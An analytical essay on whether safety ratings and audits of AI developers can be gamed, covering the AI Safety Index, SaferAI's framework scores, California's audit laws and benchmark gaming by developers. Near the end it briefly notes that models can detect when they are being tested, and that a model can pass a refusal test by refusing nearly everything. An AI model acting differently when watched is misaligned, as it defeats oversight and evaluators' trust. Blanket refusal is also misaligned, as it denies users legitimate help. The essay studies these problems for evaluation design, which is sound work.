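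## Would safety ratings and audits of AI developers be gamed?

Several outside bodies already grade AI developers on safety, but little money depends on the grades, so there is hardly any direct evidence that developers game them. The grading methods show which changes would raise a grade. Capability benchmarks, where a good score helps sell a product, also show how developers behave when more is at stake.

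### Grades for what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a scale from A+ to F. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mainly from the companies' published documents, but also from news reports, outside safety tests and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

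Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They had a common description of what each grade required, but decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came top with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and the other three an F. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so it missed the higher grade by two hundredths of a point. (The report's table gives it a C and the text a C+.)

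The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on standard safety tests of the models, and one covers serious incidents and the company's response. Most of the others depend largely on what a company has published, promised or reported about itself. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

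A company could raise its grade without making its models any safer. xAI averaged 0.65, just short of a D−, and got a D for information sharing. If it matched OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a B− in that area, its average would rise to about 0.9 and its overall grade from F to D−. The added disclosure would be useful, because it helps to know what instructions a company gives its model or which incidents it has reported to governments. But a reader who saw only the overall grade might think that xAI's models had become less dangerous.

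The reviewers look beyond written policies when they can. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could do so only because the matter had become public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. A company may have a clean record only because it discloses very little, like a nursing home that does not report its residents' falls.

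### Scoring the frameworks line by line

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades only the text of safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

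Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of any peer on every criterion would score 54 percent, triple the median. (The body of the paper also gives 51 percent, apparently because it uses a lower figure for one of the four areas.)

| Company | Overall grade in the 2026 index | Grade for safety frameworks in the index | Score on the 65 criteria |
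|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The index graded newer versions of some frameworks, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, how companies rank depends partly on what a rating measures. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index, which covers research and testing as well as policy, but slightly behind on the 65 criteria, because Meta's framework contains more commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release. Both results may be fair, but each company can advertise the one it prefers.

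Stelling and colleagues present the 54 percent as evidence that companies could do much better with practices that already exist. But a company could also reach that score by editing a document. They published the score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. This helps a company that only wants the points as much as one that wants to manage risk better. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and any of them could gain points by promising one, because the criteria don't test whether the auditors are any good. A company could also score well for setting capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

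Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

The two ratings are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute bases its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's, so a framework written to satisfy one set of criteria will probably do well on both, although the institute's reviewers assign their own grades. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, so it was partly grading its own advice when it assessed that framework, which came third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help, and nothing suggests that they favoured G42.

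California law gives companies some reason not to promise too much. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for these duties to apply, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine may also not apply to the promises that earned a company its grade. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its separate legal compliance document because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive.

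### What depends on a grade

At present, a good grade mainly brings a better reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators, but the effect does not seem strong. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which one reviewer for the index said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its overall grade stayed at C+, still the highest. xAI declined to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh.

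If a government bought AI services only from developers with at least a C, reviewers would face much more pressure than they do now. Google DeepMind averaged 2.01, so it would qualify by one hundredth of a point. If four reviewers graded an area and one changed a C to a C−, the company's average would fall by 0.0125, which could disqualify it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which would give reviewers some protection.

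Insurers could charge less to cover a developer with a good rating, and they would have a reason to check the rating because they would pay for an accident it failed to predict. Purchasing officials who only need a supplier with the right grade would have less reason to care whether the grade was accurate, like the banks that bought AAA bonds to reduce the capital they had to hold.

The largest reward would be a licence to release a model, or protection from lawsuits. California considered such protection in a 2025 draft of SB 813. The draft would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation chosen by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A developer that expected to pay $100 million in damages would have gained up to that amount from a certificate, whether or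 not its model was safe.

Legislators removed the immunity. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. If an audit persuaded courts to reduce the same damages by a tenth, it would be worth $10 million. That is still much more than most audits are likely to cost, so it matters a great deal who does the audit.

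### Who would choose and pay the auditor

California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both bills and a software trade association opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The association argued that California would create its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready.

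Under SB 813, the state can designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. Those that do can choose the organisation and pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these auditors must not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also must not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past year, was responsible at the company for what is being audited.

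These rules are sensible, but auditors still have a reason to please the company, because it can hire someone else next time, as the plants in Gujarat could. SB 813 itself does not stop a developer from approaching several organisations and hiring the most lenient. The state can suspend or remove an organisation for misrepresentation or conflicts of interest, but only if it discovers them.

The audits may work better alongside ratings than alone. An audit report under AB 1405 must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and modest standards are easy to follow. A framework grade rewards ambitious promises, whether or not the company keeps them. To get both a good grade and a clean audit, a company would have to make ambitious promises and keep them.

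Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered the state to apply parts of them earlier. He also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on whether verification organisations should work inside frontier developers and check their frameworks and risk assessments. On-site auditors would see more, but they could become more dependent on the company's goodwill.

Illinois goes further than California, because its SB 315 will make audits compulsory from 2028. The requirement will give auditors steady work, but it won't make them independent if developers still choose and pay them, as they presumably will.

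The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the companies will probably choose and pay their own auditors here too.

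If the government tries to improve audits by paying auditors for each violation they catch, it can leave them with no reason to invest in becoming good at catching violations. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows this in a model where developers see how good an auditor is before they decide how careful to be. A good auditor deters violations, so it finds none and earns no reward.

Bova et al. recommend that the government pay auditors unless it finds that they missed a violation. Suppose it pays 4, good auditing costs 1 more than careless auditing, and developers cut corners whenever the auditor is careless. A good auditor earns 4 − 1 = 3, and a careless one earns 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the probability that the government discovers the violation. Good auditing is more profitable if *q* is more than a quarter, so the government needs an effective way to find violations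 itself, such as Gujarat's back-checks. In the model, these incentives have weaker effects with about ten AI developers than with 50, and the number of frontier developers is closer to ten.

### How developers treat scores that matter

Developers already compete intensely over capability benchmarks. On Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

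Some versions score higher by luck. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. Shopping among rating agencies inflates bond ratings in much the same way.

Arena's operators replied that they invited all developers to submit more models. It is also normal for a company to try several versions of a product and sell the one people like best. But the Llama 4 model that Meta promoted with a high Arena ranking was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. The public version later ranked far lower.

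A score can also depend on the test set-up. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. The higher score may better show what the model can do with good tools, but only that score supports OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

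On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could prefer the set-up that gives the lower score. If a score of 80 percent triggered expensive safeguards, Astra would be far below the threshold with the standard set-up and far above it with the other. A developer that wanted the lower label could argue that the standard set-up is the fairer comparison.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A developer that ran its own safety tests could try several formats and report the best result. Models can also detect when they are being tested, as Gasser and colleagues note, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

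This evidence concerns capability scores, which bring in customers and investors. It suggests that some developers would manipulate safety grades if contracts or licences depended on them, but it does not show that developers do so today.

### Ratings that are harder to game

Gasser and colleagues propose using several measures that constrain one another, without combining them into a single score. For example, a model can do well on a test of refusing dangerous requests by refusing nearly everything, but it would then do badly on a test of helping with harmless ones. The Future of Life Institute publishes its six area grades separately, which helps. But it also averages them, so Meta's F for existential safety is not visible in its overall D+.

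They would also have every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone confirmed that it still measured what it should. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and gains on a test that do not appear in real use. The reviews should involve several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company cannot influence all of them in the same way.

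Replacing measures when they expire makes it harder to see whether a company has improved. The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition for this reason, and SaferAI also keeps its method fixed. A rating body could keep a stable set of published measures and add some tests that it does not announce in advance.

Checks after release are probably the most valuable of these proposals, because a developer has less control over what millions of users do than over a test. They are also the least developed. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which NIST, the US standards agency, found that methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still immature. Monitoring can also become less reliable over time, especially if regulators learn about incidents only from the developer.

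Levy and Perl suggest a certificate with a numerical standard. A public authority would decide, in place of the developer, how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. A statistical test would put an upper limit on the system's failure rate without access to its inner workings. Anyone who repeated the test against the same standard could confirm or overturn the certificate.

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, however. Testers who try random inputs need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets aviation's limit for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Levy and Perl's method needs fewer trials because it assumes a particular statistical pattern in the system's confidence scores,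 but not every system fits that pattern. Their example is an automatic braking system. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, so it would be of little help in deciding whether a model gives dangerous assistance to a determined criminal.

### Would a flawed rating still be useful?

Stelling and colleagues argue that public grading helps even when the grades are imperfect. Once one company has published detailed capability thresholds, its rivals can hardly say that this is impractical. A list of specific gaps shows a company what to fix, and repeated grading makes it easier to notice when a company quietly drops a promise. The grader's published suggestions help in these ways, but they also show companies how to collect points.

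Disclosure has increased since the grading began. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies had tested their models for serious risks, though it described the external reviews as "far from independent". By summer 2026, five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching at the same time, and may well have done more than the grades to increase disclosure.

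Some of what companies disclose is unflattering, which makes it more credible. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A rating body can encourage such admissions by penalising them less than silence. If it penalises them more, companies will learn to disclose only what helps their grade.

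Later editions of the index should make it easier to judge whether companies are gaming it. If companies' grades for frameworks and information sharing rise but their results on outside safety tests and their records of serious incidents do not improve, the extra documents have probably done little for safety.
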